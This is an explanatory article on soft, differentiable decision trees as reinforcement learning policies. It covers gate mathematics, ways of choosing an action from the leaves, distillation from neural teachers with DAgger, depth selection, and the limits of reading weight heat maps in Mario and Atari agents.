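# Soft and differentiable decision trees as reinforcement learning policies

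## What a soft decision tree is and how it chooses actions

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. An input enters at the top node, the root. Each inner node tests the input and sends it down one of two branches until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A soft decision tree has the same shape, but each test gives a probability instead of a yes or no, so every input goes down both branches, weighted by their probabilities. Many papers call this a differentiable decision tree. The probabilities make the tree a smooth function of its parameters, so gradient descent can train all of them together, as it does in neural networks, by repeatedly adjusting each one in the direction that reduces the error.

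In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from trial and reward, a soft decision tree can replace the neural network that normally picks the actions. The hope is that the tree will learn like a network and still be readable by a person afterwards. Whether it can do both depends a good deal on what happens when someone turns its probabilities back into yes-or-no decisions.

### States, actions and returns

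Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step, the agent observes a state, which is a list of numbers describing the situation, and takes an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. In CartPole, the usual beginner's problem, the agent tries to balance a pole hinged on a cart. The state is four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), the actions are "push left" and "push right", and the agent earns one point for each step that the pole stays up. The total reward over an episode is called the return. A policy is a rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each action, and training aims to find a policy with a high expected return.

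Q-learning estimates how much future reward will follow each action in each state and takes the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters to make actions that led to high returns more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how much one update can change an action's probability. Actor-critic methods train the policy, called the actor, alongside a critic that estimates the future reward to expect from a state. This estimate gives the actor a baseline to learn against.

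The critic is used only during training, so it doesn't need to be interpretable. In *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, Yang (2026) therefore uses a soft tree for the actor and an ordinary neural network for the critic.

### Why a crisp tree gives its tests no gradient

An ordinary decision tree, here called crisp, has at each inner node one feature $x_j$ and one threshold $\varphi$. The test $\mu(x)$ equals 1 if $x_j > \varphi$ and 0 otherwise. The output of the whole tree is then a recursion:

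$$T(x) = \mu(x)\,T_{\text{left}}(x) + (1-\mu(x))\,T_{\text{right}}(x)$$

Since $\mu$ is always 0 or 1, one of the two terms vanishes at every node, and a single path remains.

Now take a CartPole tree with one test: push right if the pole leans more than 0.02 radians to the right. Suppose the pole leans 0.05. Moving the threshold to 0.03 changes nothing, and neither does moving it to 0.049. Past 0.05 the action flips all at once. The derivative of the output with respect to the threshold is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. A policy gradient multiplies the return by the derivative of the log-probability of the action taken, and zero times any return is zero. However well or badly the episode went, the threshold stays where it was. The choice of feature is worse still, because $j$ is a whole number and there is nothing between feature 2 and feature 3 to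 slide through. (The leaves are no trouble. If a leaf stores action probabilities, gradient descent can adjust those even in a crisp tree.)

*Backpropagation in Decision Trees for Regression* (Medina-Chico, Suárez and Lutsko, 2001) describes the same problem in trees that predict numbers. The tests are step functions, and standard optimization routines need smooth functions. The usual tree-building algorithms, of which CART (classification and regression trees) is the best known, don't use gradients. They search a fixed data set for the best single split, divide the data there, and repeat the search in each part.

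Reinforcement learning has no fixed data set in which to search for splits. As the policy improves, the agent reaches different states, and a split that suited earlier data may become useless. Some earlier researchers grew trees greedily, and others refitted the whole tree from scratch as the policy changed. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the first approach never updates the entire tree, and that the second scales poorly and isn't guaranteed to converge.

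### Gates, paths and leaves

The soft tree replaces the step with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The gate at an inner node is

$$g(x) = \sigma\big(\alpha(w\cdot x - \varphi)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and it gives the probability of the left branch; the right branch gets $1-g(x)$. The vector $w$ holds one weight per feature, $w\cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the features, $\varphi$ is the threshold, and $\alpha$ is the steepness, or inverse temperature. Conventions vary a little. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let the gate stand for the right branch and add a bias where this formula subtracts a threshold, which comes to the same function with the branches swapped.

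An input exactly at the threshold splits evenly between the two branches. For an input 0.1 above it, a steepness $\alpha$ of 1 gives a gate of about 0.52, a steepness of 10 gives 0.73, and a steepness of 100 gives 0.99995. Medina-Chico and colleagues describe the threshold as widened into a band. Inputs inside the band go both ways in substantial proportions, and inputs outside it go almost entirely one way. The gate lies between 0.05 and 0.95 within about $2.9/\alpha$ of the threshold. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the band's width shrinks to zero and the gate becomes a yes-or-no test on $w\cdot x$.

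The parameter $\alpha$ is convenient but redundant, since multiplying $w$ and $\varphi$ by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\alpha$ by ten. Frosst and Hinton added it to keep the tree from making very soft decisions.

The gain from all this shows up in the derivative. Take a tree with one gate and two leaves, and let $y_L$ and $y_R$ be the probabilities that the left and right leaf give to some action. The output is $f = g\,y_L + (1-g)\,y_R$, and

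$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \varphi} = -\alpha\,(y_L - y_R)\,g(1-g)$$

If the two leaves agree, moving the boundary between them doesn't change the output, so the derivative is zero. If they disagree, every input produces a nonzero derivative for the threshold. Its size depends on $g(1-g)$, which is 0.25 at the threshold but only about 0.01 once the gate reaches 0.99. A steep gate therefore resembles a crisp test, but for most inputs it also provides almost no gradient. Frosst and Hinton found that training stalled on plateaus where a node sent nearly every input to one side and the gradient at that node was close to zero.

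A complete tree of depth $d$ has $2^d-1$ gates and $2^d$ leaves. The probability of reaching leaf $\ell$, its path probability, is the product of the branch probabilities on the way down:

$$P^{\ell}(x) = \prod_{i\in L_\ell} g_i(x)\prod_{i\in R_\ell}\big(1-g_i(x)\big)$$

Here $L_\ell$ contains the nodes where the path to $\ell$ turns left, and $R_\ell$ contains those where it turns right. These probabilities sum to one over all the leaves.

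Each leaf stores a leaf distribution, a probability for every action. Training adjusts a set of unrestricted scores $\theta^{\ell}_a$ at the leaf, and the softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the sum) makes probabilities of them:

$$Q^{\ell}_a = \frac{\exp(\theta^{\ell}_a)}{\sum_b \exp(\theta^{\ell}_b)}$$

The state $x$ does not appear in that formula, so after training each leaf gives the same distribution for every input, and only the gates depend on the state. These models are small. The depth-3 tree that Yang trains on CartPole has 51 parameters, not counting steepness. Its seven gates have four weights and a threshold each, and its eight leaves have two scores each.

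### Three ways to get an action out of the leaves

Given a state, the gates of a soft decision tree assign a probability to each path, so every leaf can influence the action. Researchers use three methods to select an action from the leaves, and the method affects both how the policy behaves and how long its explanation is.

For a given CartPole state, the gates of a depth-2 tree might be 0.8 at the root, 0.6 at the root's left child, and 0.3 at its right child.

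| Path from the root | Path probability | Leaf's probability of "push left" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.432 |
| left, right | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.064 |
| right, left | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| right, right | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.014 |

Mixing the leaf probabilities means adding up the last column, which gives 0.54. Silva and colleagues define their tree policy this way:

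$$\pi(a\mid x) = \sum_\ell P^{\ell}(x)\,Q^{\ell}_a$$

There is a neat equivalent. Walk down the tree, toss a biased coin at each gate, and draw an action from whichever leaf you land on. Over many tosses you will push left 54% of the time. (For Q-learning the leaves hold reward estimates in place of probabilities, and the same weighted sum yields the estimate for the state.)

Following the most probable leaf means taking the path with probability 0.48 and ignoring the rest, which gives an answer of 0.9. Frosst and Hinton report their results under this rule, and *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) adopts it for trees that model physicians' treatment decisions.

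The third rule averages the raw scores, weighted by path probability, and applies softmax once at the end:

$$\pi(a\mid x) = \text{softmax}_a\Big(\sum_\ell P^{\ell}(x)\,\theta^{\ell}\Big)$$

Yang uses this one. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the actions' scores, which is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ at a leaf with probability $p$. For the four leaves above, the differences are 2.20, −1.39, 0 and −2.20. Their weighted sum is 0.30, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.58.

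The mixture of probabilities and the softmax of mixed scores can differ much more than the 0.54 and 0.58 in this example. If the first leaf's probability of pushing left rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the mixture of probabilities rises only to 0.59, because no leaf can add more than its own path probability. The softmax of mixed scores rises to 0.93, because scores have no upper limit, so a leaf that receives less than half of the input can nearly determine the action alone. If the first leaf's probability instead falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the most probable leaf still favours pushing left, at 0.7, but the mixture of probabilities falls to 0.44 and the softmax of mixed scores to 0.41. With the same gates and leaves, an agent that takes the likelier action would then push left if it used the most probable leaf and right if it used either of the other two rules.

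Using the most probable leaf makes the tree's answer easier to explain. In a tree of depth 8, the explanation needs only the eight gates on one path, whereas under either mixing rule all 255 gates affect the result. Frosst and Hinton gave up mixing because they found it only marginally more accurate on their classification tasks.

Using only the most probable leaf makes the output jump again when the top leaf changes. The gates get no gradient through this hard choice, so Frosst and Hinton train with every leaf weighted by its path probability and switch to the single leaf for the output. The function they train therefore differs from the one they use. The difference was slight for a classifier, but it may matter more for a policy, because a different action now leads to different states later. In the example tree, the switch alone changes the output from 0.54 to 0.9, with the splits unchanged.

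### Oblique and axis-aligned splits

A test on a single feature, such as "the pole's angle is above 0.02", is called an axis-aligned split because its boundary in state space is perpendicular to that feature's axis. Since $w\cdot x$ can combine every feature, the gate formula can also produce an oblique split, whose boundary can tilt in any direction. A tree of axis-aligned splits has to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase, which needs a node for each step.

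*Soft Decision Trees*, a 2012 conference paper by İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın, compared soft trees with crisp axis-aligned trees on twenty data sets. On the ten regression sets, the soft trees were always smaller, and they were significantly more accurate on six and tied on four. On one of these sets, the soft tree had 3 nodes and the crisp tree had 201. On the ten classification sets, the soft trees were usually far smaller, but they were more accurate on only three, less accurate on two and tied on five.

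The comparison also included crisp trees with oblique splits. On classification, these beat the soft trees three times, lost once, and were mostly even smaller. So softness helps when the target is smooth, but in classification most of the benefit seems to come from the oblique splits. Choosing between "push left" and "push right" looks more like classification. The experiments involved no reinforcement learning, but if the result carries over to policies, soft gates matter mainly for training, and the oblique splits are more important to keep.

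The oblique split also makes the tree hard to read. Silva and colleagues say a trained soft tree is not yet interpretable because each node tests a combination of features and the sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1. A reader can partly get around the second problem by treating 0.97 as a yes, but the first is harder to deal with. For example, a CartPole node might test whether 0.3 times the position, plus 0.5 times the velocity, plus 1.2 times the angle, plus 0.9 times the angular velocity exceeds 0.1. Anyone can compute this sum, but it adds metres to radians per second, and few people could say which situations the test separates.

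Yang puts numbers on the problem. Let $\rho_j$ be feature $j$'s share of the total absolute weight at a node. The effective number of features is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \rho_j^2}$$

which equals 1 when a single feature carries all the weight and 4 when four features share it equally. Soft trees trained with PPO, with no pressure towards simpler splits, averaged 2.94 effective features out of 4 on CartPole and 9.46 out of 14 on MiniPacman, a small maze game. In the MiniPacman tree the heaviest feature at a node held only 18% of the weight on average. A path through that tree crosses four gates, so a full account of one decision would have to weigh something like 38 feature contributions.

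Both trees solved their tasks in every evaluation episode, so poor training does not explain the tangled weights. The figures are more an illustration than an estimate, because they come from one representative run per game, in a preprint based on a master's dissertation, and because weight shares depend on how the features are scaled.

Dense splits are easier to interpret when the features are pixels, because each node's weights can be displayed as an image. Frosst and Hinton do this for a tree that classifies handwritten digits, and the image for one node shows a filter for the two strokes that would turn a 3 into an 8. Weights on a state made of positions, speeds and flags don't form a picture like this.

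### Where soft trees came from, and two routes to a policy

Soft decision trees predate deep learning. In *Globally optimal fuzzy decision trees for classification and regression*, Suárez and Lutsko (1999) built a CART tree in the ordinary way, kept its structure but made its splits soft, and tuned them with a rule similar to backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in neural networks. Their abstract describes the result as still easy to interpret. Two years later, Suárez and Lutsko, writing with Medina-Chico, acknowledged that the soft tree loses some interpretability because no single leaf is responsible for a prediction. They also compared it to a hierarchical mixture of experts, a 1994 design in which gating functions blend the outputs of many small models.

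İrsoy and colleagues grew the tree node by node instead of starting with a predefined structure, keeping a split only if it improved accuracy on held-out data. Random starting values worked poorly for them, so they started each new gate as the best hard split and softened it from there. Frosst and Hinton fixed the tree's size in advance and trained all the parameters at once. All of this work dealt with prediction from fixed data sets. Silva and colleagues say they were the first to train such trees online, by reinforcement learning.

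A soft tree policy can be trained through distillation or directly. Distillation first trains a neural network, the teacher, and then fits the tree to the teacher's outputs. Frosst and Hinton did this for classifiers, using a loss that compares each leaf's distribution to the target and weights the comparison by the leaf's path probability. For a policy, the teacher is a trained agent, and the tree learns to match its actions. Pace and colleagues similarly use people as teachers, training trees on recorded clinical decisions without rewards. Direct training uses the tree as the actor from the first episode, without a teacher, and adjusts its gates based on the rewards it collects. Silva and colleagues train their trees this way with PPO.

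Distillation trains the tree to copy an existing policy, which gives gradient descent a stable target, but that policy was trained without accounting for what a small tree can express. Direct training optimizes the tree for its own return, though the states it learns from change with every update.

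## Distilling a trained network into a soft tree

Distillation starts with a teacher network that already performs the task well. The teacher plays many episodes while a program records each state and the probability the teacher assigns to each action. The experimenter chooses the tree's depth, and gradient descent adjusts its gates and leaves until its outputs are close to the recorded probabilities. The experimenter then tests the tree on new episodes, because a tree that closely matches the recorded data can still act badly.

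Frosst and Hinton noted that a trained network can label as much unlabelled input as is available. The extra data helps a tree especially, since its lower nodes receive only a small fraction of the examples. In reinforcement learning, the teacher network also produces the inputs by continuing to play.

A teacher trained by Q-learning outputs reward estimates, but this distillation method needs action probabilities. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) converts the estimates with a softmax, but the result depends on the scale of the rewards. For example, estimates of 50.0 and 50.5 become probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62, although the teacher would take the second action every time. The alternative is to record only the chosen action, which hides how close the estimates were.

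### The loss at the leaves

Write $\pi^*(a\mid x)$ for the teacher's probability of action $a$ in state $x$. Frosst and Hinton's loss for one state is the cross-entropy between the teacher and each leaf, weighted by the leaf's path probability:

$$L(x) = -\sum_\ell P^\ell(x)\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid x)\,\log Q^\ell_a$$

(The 2017 paper prints an extra logarithm around the whole sum. The sum is never positive, so that logarithm would be undefined. Pace and colleagues give the usable form.)

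If the teacher pushes left with probability 0.9, the cross-entropies at the four leaves of the previous section's depth-2 CartPole tree are 0.33, 1.47, 0.69 and 2.08, and their weighted total is 0.96. Mixing the leaves first gives a 0.54 probability of pushing left, and the cross-entropy between the teacher and this mixture is only 0.63. The leaf-by-leaf loss is higher because errors in opposite directions at different leaves can't cancel out. That loss suits a tree that will later act on its most probable leaf alone.

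Training can lower the 0.96 by changing the leaves or by sending the state elsewhere. At the root's left child, the left leaf has a cross-entropy of 0.33 and the right leaf 1.47, so gradient descent raises that gate for this state. For fixed gates, the best distribution at a leaf is the teacher's average over all recorded states, weighted by how strongly each state reaches the leaf:

$$Q^\ell_a = \frac{\sum_x P^\ell(x)\,\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\sum_x P^\ell(x)}$$

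If a leaf receives equal shares of states where the teacher pushes left and states where it pushes right, the leaf's action probabilities settle near 50/50. Only the gates can separate the two groups of states.

The exact form of the loss seems to matter little. Pace and colleagues tried three versions, using records of Alzheimer's patients to train a tree to predict whether a doctor would order a brain scan. The tree matched 78% of the doctors' actions with the leaf-by-leaf loss, 76% with a loss on the mixture, and 77% with a loss on the most probable leaf. The standard errors were about one percentage point.

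### Keeping both branches in use

To free gates that are stuck on one branch, Frosst and Hinton add a penalty on uneven splits. For node $i$, let $P^i(x)$ be the probability of reaching it and $g_i(x)$ its gate. The share of its traffic that takes the gate's branch is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_x P^i(x)\,g_i(x)}{\sum_x P^i(x)}$$

and the penalty, with an overall strength $\lambda$ and the node's depth $d_i$, is

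$$C = -\lambda \sum_i 2^{-d_i}\left[\tfrac12\log s_i + \tfrac12\log(1-s_i)\right]$$

The bracket, with its minus sign, is 0.69 for an even split, 1.20 for a 90/10 split and 2.31 for 99/1. The penalty works because it keeps a substantial gradient when a gate saturates and the ordinary loss's gradient nearly vanishes. If a node's gate is 0.99 for every input, for example, the ordinary loss's gradient with respect to the gate's weights is scaled by $g(1-g)$, about 0.01, while the penalty's gradient with respect to the sigmoid's input is $g-0.5$, or 0.49.

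The factor $2^{-d_i}$ halves the penalty at each level down. Since the number of nodes doubles at each level, every level has the same total weight. Frosst and Hinton added the decay because a node near the bottom may handle only two classes in unequal proportions, and forcing it to split evenly would hurt accuracy. So few examples in each training batch reach the deep nodes that $s_i$ also becomes noisy there, so Frosst and Hinton averaged it over a window that lengthens exponentially with depth. Both changes improved test accuracy.

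A policy may also need uneven splits near the top. A rare emergency, such as a cart about to run off its track, might need its own branch even if the agent uses it only 2% of the time. Pace and colleagues kept the penalty but found that it mostly made results more consistent between runs and did little to improve accuracy. It therefore looks more like a safeguard against bad runs than an essential part of the method.

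The 2017 paper gives no value for the steepness, so that setting is harder to reproduce. Pace and colleagues omit it and let training determine how large the weights grow.

### What distillation gained for classifiers

Frosst and Hinton tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), positions from the game Connect 4, and numerical descriptions of printed capital letters. For the letters, the teacher was an ensemble of networks. The figures below are test accuracies.

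| Data set | Tree depth | Teacher | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 8 | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% |
| Connect 4 | 8 | not given | 78.63% | 80.60% |
| Letters | 9 | 95.9% | 78.0% | 81.0% |

For the digits, the targets combined the true labels with the network's predictions, and distillation closed about half the gap between the tree and the network. For the letters, it closed only 3 percentage points of a 17.9-point gap. The letters are described by a short list of numbers, so they resemble the state of a control task more than images do. Distillation clearly helped in every case, but it couldn't overcome the small tree's limited capacity.

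### When the tree leaves the teacher's states

A policy's mistakes, unlike a classifier's, affect its later inputs, and a few of them may take the agent to states the teacher never visited. The training data contain little or nothing about such states, so further mistakes become more likely. Researchers call this mismatch between the states in the training data and those the agent visits covariate shift. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a student's limited capacity as one reason it can't fully replicate the expert, and a small tree has very little capacity.

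Li and colleagues restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. Let an episode last $H$ steps, let each step cost at most 1, and let the student err with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on the teacher's states. Then the total costs satisfy

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + H^2\varepsilon$$

The $H$ is squared because there are $H$ chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $H$ remaining steps. With 200 steps and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives an extra cost that could be as high as 400, which is more than the maximum cost of a whole episode. So 99% agreement doesn't guarantee good performance here, though the tree may still do well because many tasks let an agent recover from mistakes.

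DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a training loop that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. It collects labels where the student actually goes:

1. Train a tree on the teacher's recorded states.
2. Let the tree act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Query the teacher for its action probabilities in those states.
4. Add these pairs to the earlier data, train again, and go back to step 2.

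This reduces the error's growth with episode length from quadratic to linear, according to *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026). The loop needs a teacher that can answer new queries, such as a neural network, rather than a fixed dataset such as old hospital records.

Training on the states the student visits can help even without extra labels. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tested this on a robot that retrieves objects from a pile. With 26,373 labels in both cases, training on the teacher's states gave 66.7% success and training on the student's states gave 87.8%. Increasing the labels on teacher states to 111,555 raised success to only 78.8%, while three rounds of DAgger with the same number of labels reached 90.7%. Most of the gain came in the first round. The student wasn't a tree, but the comparison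 separates the effect of which states are labeled from the effect of how many labels there are unusually well.

Most published examples with trees use crisp ones. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses DAgger to distil an agent into a decision tree. The DAgger loop does not depend on the type of student, and a soft tree could continue from its previous weights each round, whereas a crisp tree usually has to be rebuilt. This advantage is plausible but has not been well tested in published work.

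DAgger also has a drawback when the tree is meant to explain the teacher. Li and colleagues object that some of the added states might never occur under the teacher, yet they influence the tree's structure. A small tree may use some of its few nodes to recover from its own errors, which is useful for control but reveals little about how the teacher plays.

### Soft and crisp trees from the same teachers

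Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distilled soft and crisp trees from the same deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks trained by Q-learning. They used plain imitation and left DAgger to future work. The crisp trees came from a standard tree-building algorithm, not from converting the soft trees.

In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, losing one point per step for up to 200 steps. The state contains only the car's position and velocity. The teacher, with 1,419 parameters, averaged a return of −154.05 over 100 episodes. The researchers recorded 1,500 episodes, balanced the data so that each of the three actions appeared equally often, and trained both kinds of tree at depths 2 to 9 on 167,085 examples.

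Besides return and parameter count, they measured how often a tree chose the teacher's action on a 100-by-100 grid of states. They also ran the tree and the teacher from the same 400 starting states and compared their returns. Agreement on actions predicted performance better than this comparison of returns did.

The best soft tree had depth 5 and 190 parameters, about 13% as many as the teacher. Every soft tree had a lower mean return than the teacher, though the best one's confidence interval overlapped the teacher's. The crisp trees kept improving with depth and matched or slightly beat the teacher from depth 7 onwards. Dahlin and colleagues report 330 parameters for the depth-7 crisp tree, counting two per test. A binary tree of that depth has at most 127 tests, or 254 parameters, so their size comparison is only rough.

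They suggest that the deeper soft trees overfitted. This is surprising, because even the depth-9 soft tree had only about 3,000 parameters for 167,085 examples, and the crisp trees improved on the same data. It seems at least as likely that the deep soft trees were hard to train.

CartPole was easier. The teacher scored the maximum of 200 in every episode, and so did a soft tree with 52 parameters and a crisp tree with 6. In CarRacing, where the state is an image of 96 by 96 pixels, the soft trees failed to complete the task, and Dahlin and colleagues dropped them. They may have failed because each soft gate would need 9,216 weights for such an image, while the single-track data sets held only 2,310 to 3,320 examples. Crisp trees of depth 16 matched the teacher on single tracks, and one of depth 20 matched it on a set of three tracks. However, the car started from the same point every time,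 so these deep trees may have mostly memorized a lap.

On this evidence, an ordinary crisp tree might be better for someone who has a good teacher and only wants to copy it. A soft tree is more useful if training will continue on reward after distillation, because gradient descent can't train an ordinary crisp tree.

### Choosing the depth

One way to choose a tree's depth is to train a tree at every depth, as Dahlin and colleagues did. POETREE, the method of Pace and colleagues, instead grows the tree during training, following İrsoy and colleagues. It starts from a trained tree of depth 2, because starting smaller led to overly simple solutions. It then replaces a leaf with a gate and two new leaves, which begin as noisy copies of the old one, and trains the new parameters. It keeps only the splits that improve predictions on held-out data. Once no leaf is worth splitting, it trains all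 the parameters together and prunes branches that inputs rarely reach.

On the Alzheimer's data, with 1,625 patients, the grown trees stopped at an average depth of 3.3. Halving the data lowered this to 2.4. Fixed trees kept fitting the training data better as they got deeper, but their test accuracy peaked at intermediate depths. The grown trees outperformed fixed trees of the same depth and had about 40% fewer parameters.

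POETREE also gives the tree a memory. Each leaf stores a short vector beside its action probabilities, and the next decision takes that vector as an extra input. When predicting scan orders, the tree scored 0.62 with this memory and 0.53 without it, while a recurrent neural network scored 0.59 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking). These modest scores measure agreement with doctors. The tree was never used to treat patients, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would drift in use.

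In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025), Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder distill a DQN that controls a heat pump into a tree. They limit the number of gates instead of the depth. After training the root, they repeatedly expand the leaf whose distribution differs most from the teacher's, using only the data that reach that leaf. One side of the tree can therefore grow much deeper than the other.

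They compared these trees with full trees of 3, 7, 15 and 31 gates on 14 unseen days. Given enough gates, the uneven trees came closer to the teacher's reward, though the results appear only as box plots, without exact values. The uneven trees also trained more steadily. In a full soft tree, a small change near the root can redirect the inputs of every node below, and Van Puyvelde and colleagues found this instability more common in deeper trees. Their method avoids it by freezing the upper gates, but this gives up joint training, a main reason for making the tree soft. POETREE keeps some of the benefit of joint training by training the whole tree in a final round.

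### Signs of a failed distillation

Averaging each node's path probability over held-out states reveals unused branches. Pace and colleagues removed branches with an average below 0.05 and lost less than 2% in accuracy. A deep tree with many such branches is effectively shallow. For a policy, it is safer to check the return after pruning, because a rarely used branch may have been preventing crashes. Some training runs fail from the start, and Pace and colleagues restarted any run whose loss fell by less than 5% in the first five epochs (passes through the data).

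High agreement with a low return is more misleading. Li and colleagues found nearly this pattern in Pong with VIPER, a version of DAgger for crisp trees that uses the teacher's reward estimates. When they trained VIPER only on the teacher's states, it matched the teacher as closely as their own method did, but it scored −7.6 against their method's 21.0. In Dahlin and colleagues' CartPole tests, the soft tree of depth 9 agreed with the teacher most often, yet it isn't among the depths they list as reaching the full score. They measured agreement on a grid that included many states a well-balanced pole rarely visits. Measuring agreement on the states the tree reaches gives a better warning of drift.

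Agreement also counts every mistake equally, whether it loses one point or the game. Li and colleagues instead weight each action by its advantage, the teacher's estimate of how much better or worse the action is than the teacher's usual play in that state. Their crisp trees, trained in some versions with an added term for plain agreement, had the highest return in 15 of 18 comparisons on three control tasks, without any new data from the student. The same weights could multiply a soft tree's loss.

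A high return doesn't show that a distilled tree explains its teacher. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), trees distilled from a PPO agent could rely on different input features than the agent did, yet perform as well or better. Trees distilled from the same teacher can also disagree with each other, so a readable tree mainly explains its own decisions.

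## Soft trees distilled from game agents: Mario and Atari

Frosst and Hinton drew a gate's weights as an image for handwritten digits. This also works for many video games, where the state is a grid or a picture. Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) tried it on an agent that plays a version of Super Mario in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in Soft Decision Trees*, to find out which parts of the scene lead the agent to which actions.

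### A tree that copies a Mario player

In the Mario AI benchmark, an agent runs and jumps through levels of blocks, coins and enemies. Coppens and colleagues took a deep network trained on this benchmark with PPO and distilled it into soft trees of predetermined depth, using Frosst and Hinton's method. They then inspected the filter, or set of weights, at each node. They described the results as preliminary steps towards interpreting the policy. Nowé, one of the four authors, later presented the work in the slides for *When RL and Control meet* (2025) as a way to find important regions of the state after training.

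*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021), a later study from the same group, describes its own Mario set-up. The agent receives a window of 10 by 10 squares centred on Mario, with a number for each square that indicates whether it is empty or holds a block, an enemy or a coin. The agent presses one of five buttons at each step, gains reward for red coins and loses reward for green and blue ones. With this input, every gate of a soft tree would have 100 weights, one per square.

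In their survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Puiutta and Veith (2020) list the Mario work but chose to discuss another tree method in detail. They objected that soft trees offer no way to extract rules, and that it was unclear whether these trees adequately explained the policy they copied. The second objection is more serious, because a filter can show where a tree's weights are large, but a further test is needed to show that the teacher, or even the tree, acts for the reason a reader infers from the filter.

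### How to read a filter

A heat map of a filter arranges the weights in the shape of the input and colours them by sign and size. If the gate gives the probability of the left branch, positive weights favour left and negative weights favour right.

Suppose one layer of a Mario grid has a 1 wherever there is an enemy and a 0 elsewhere. A gate has weight 3 on the square directly in front of Mario, 1.5 on the next square, and nearly 0 on the rest. With a threshold of 1 and a steepness of 1, the gate's value is 0.27 with no enemy, 0.62 with an enemy two squares away, and 0.88 with one directly in front. If the left branch leads to a leaf that favours jumping, "jump when an enemy is close" is a fair reading of the gate.

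But the heat map doesn't show the threshold. If the threshold were 5, the heat map would look the same, but the three gate values would be 0.01, 0.03 and 0.12, so the node would send nearly everything to the right whether or not there was an enemy.

A filter is also meaningful only for the states that reach its node. If the root sends most states with a nearby enemy to the left, its right child rarely sees one. The path probability, which is small for these states, multiplies the gradient at the right child, so that child's weight on the square in front of Mario may stay close to its random starting value. The heat map would colour this weight as brightly as a well-trained one. One correction is to multiply each weight by how much its input varies among the states that reach the node, which also fades squares that always hold the same thing.

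Numerical labels cause a different problem. If 1 stands for a block, 2 for an enemy and 3 for a coin, a square with weight $w$ adds $w$, $2w$ or $3w$ to the sum. Whatever the weight, an enemy and a coin therefore push the gate towards the same branch, the coin more strongly. Separate layers for blocks, enemies and coins remove this restriction, but each node then needs several heat maps.

The 2021 study replaced filters with rules. In an example from Nowé's slides, the agent presses right if a particular square holds a brick and another holds a red coin. Such a rule specifies both the object and its location, whereas a heat map over labels shows only the location.

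### When the picture misleads

When inputs change together, the colour of a single pixel in a weight heat map may not be meaningful, although the total weight over those pixels is. If two pixels of the same enemy are always equal, the weight pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) produce the same gate in every state, but their heat maps look quite different. Both weights receive the same gradient during training, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it.

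Moving objects are harder still, because a gate adds up its inputs and cannot combine two positions in every way a player would want. Consider a maze game in which both the player and a ghost can be anywhere, and let $p(A)$ and $q(A)$ be what the player and the ghost add to the gate's sum when they stand near place $A$. For two distant places $A$ and $B$,

$$[p(A)+q(A)] + [p(B)+q(B)] = [p(A)+q(B)] + [p(B)+q(A)]$$

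The ghost is near the player in both states on the left and far away in both states on the right. The totals are equal, so no threshold can put both dangerous states on one side and both safe states on the other. A single gate on raw pixels therefore can't test whether a ghost is near. The Mario window avoids this because Mario is always at its centre, so an enemy just ahead always appears in the same square.

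A weighted sum can represent some relations, but a heat map of its weights may be misleading. In Breakout, where a paddle at the bottom of the screen bounces a ball up into a wall of bricks, a gate can compare the horizontal positions of the ball and paddle. Its weights would rise from left to right in the rows where the ball flies and fall from left to right in the paddle's row. The heat map would be brightest at the edges of the screen, and someone might wrongly conclude that the agent bases its decisions on what happens there.

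A decision also depends on several filters. If each of the four gates on the most probable path gives its branch a probability of 0.8, the path probability is 0.41, so the four heat maps along that path account for less than half of the mixture that sets the action probabilities.

### Few soft trees play Atari

An Atari agent can receive its state as screen pixels, values from the console's memory, or a list of object positions. Memory values and positions would suit a soft tree better because there are far fewer of them than pixels. A common pixel input is a stack of four 84 by 84 frames, or 28,224 numbers. A tree with seven gates would need almost 200,000 weights for this input, and a reader would have to interpret 28 heat maps, one per frame for each gate.

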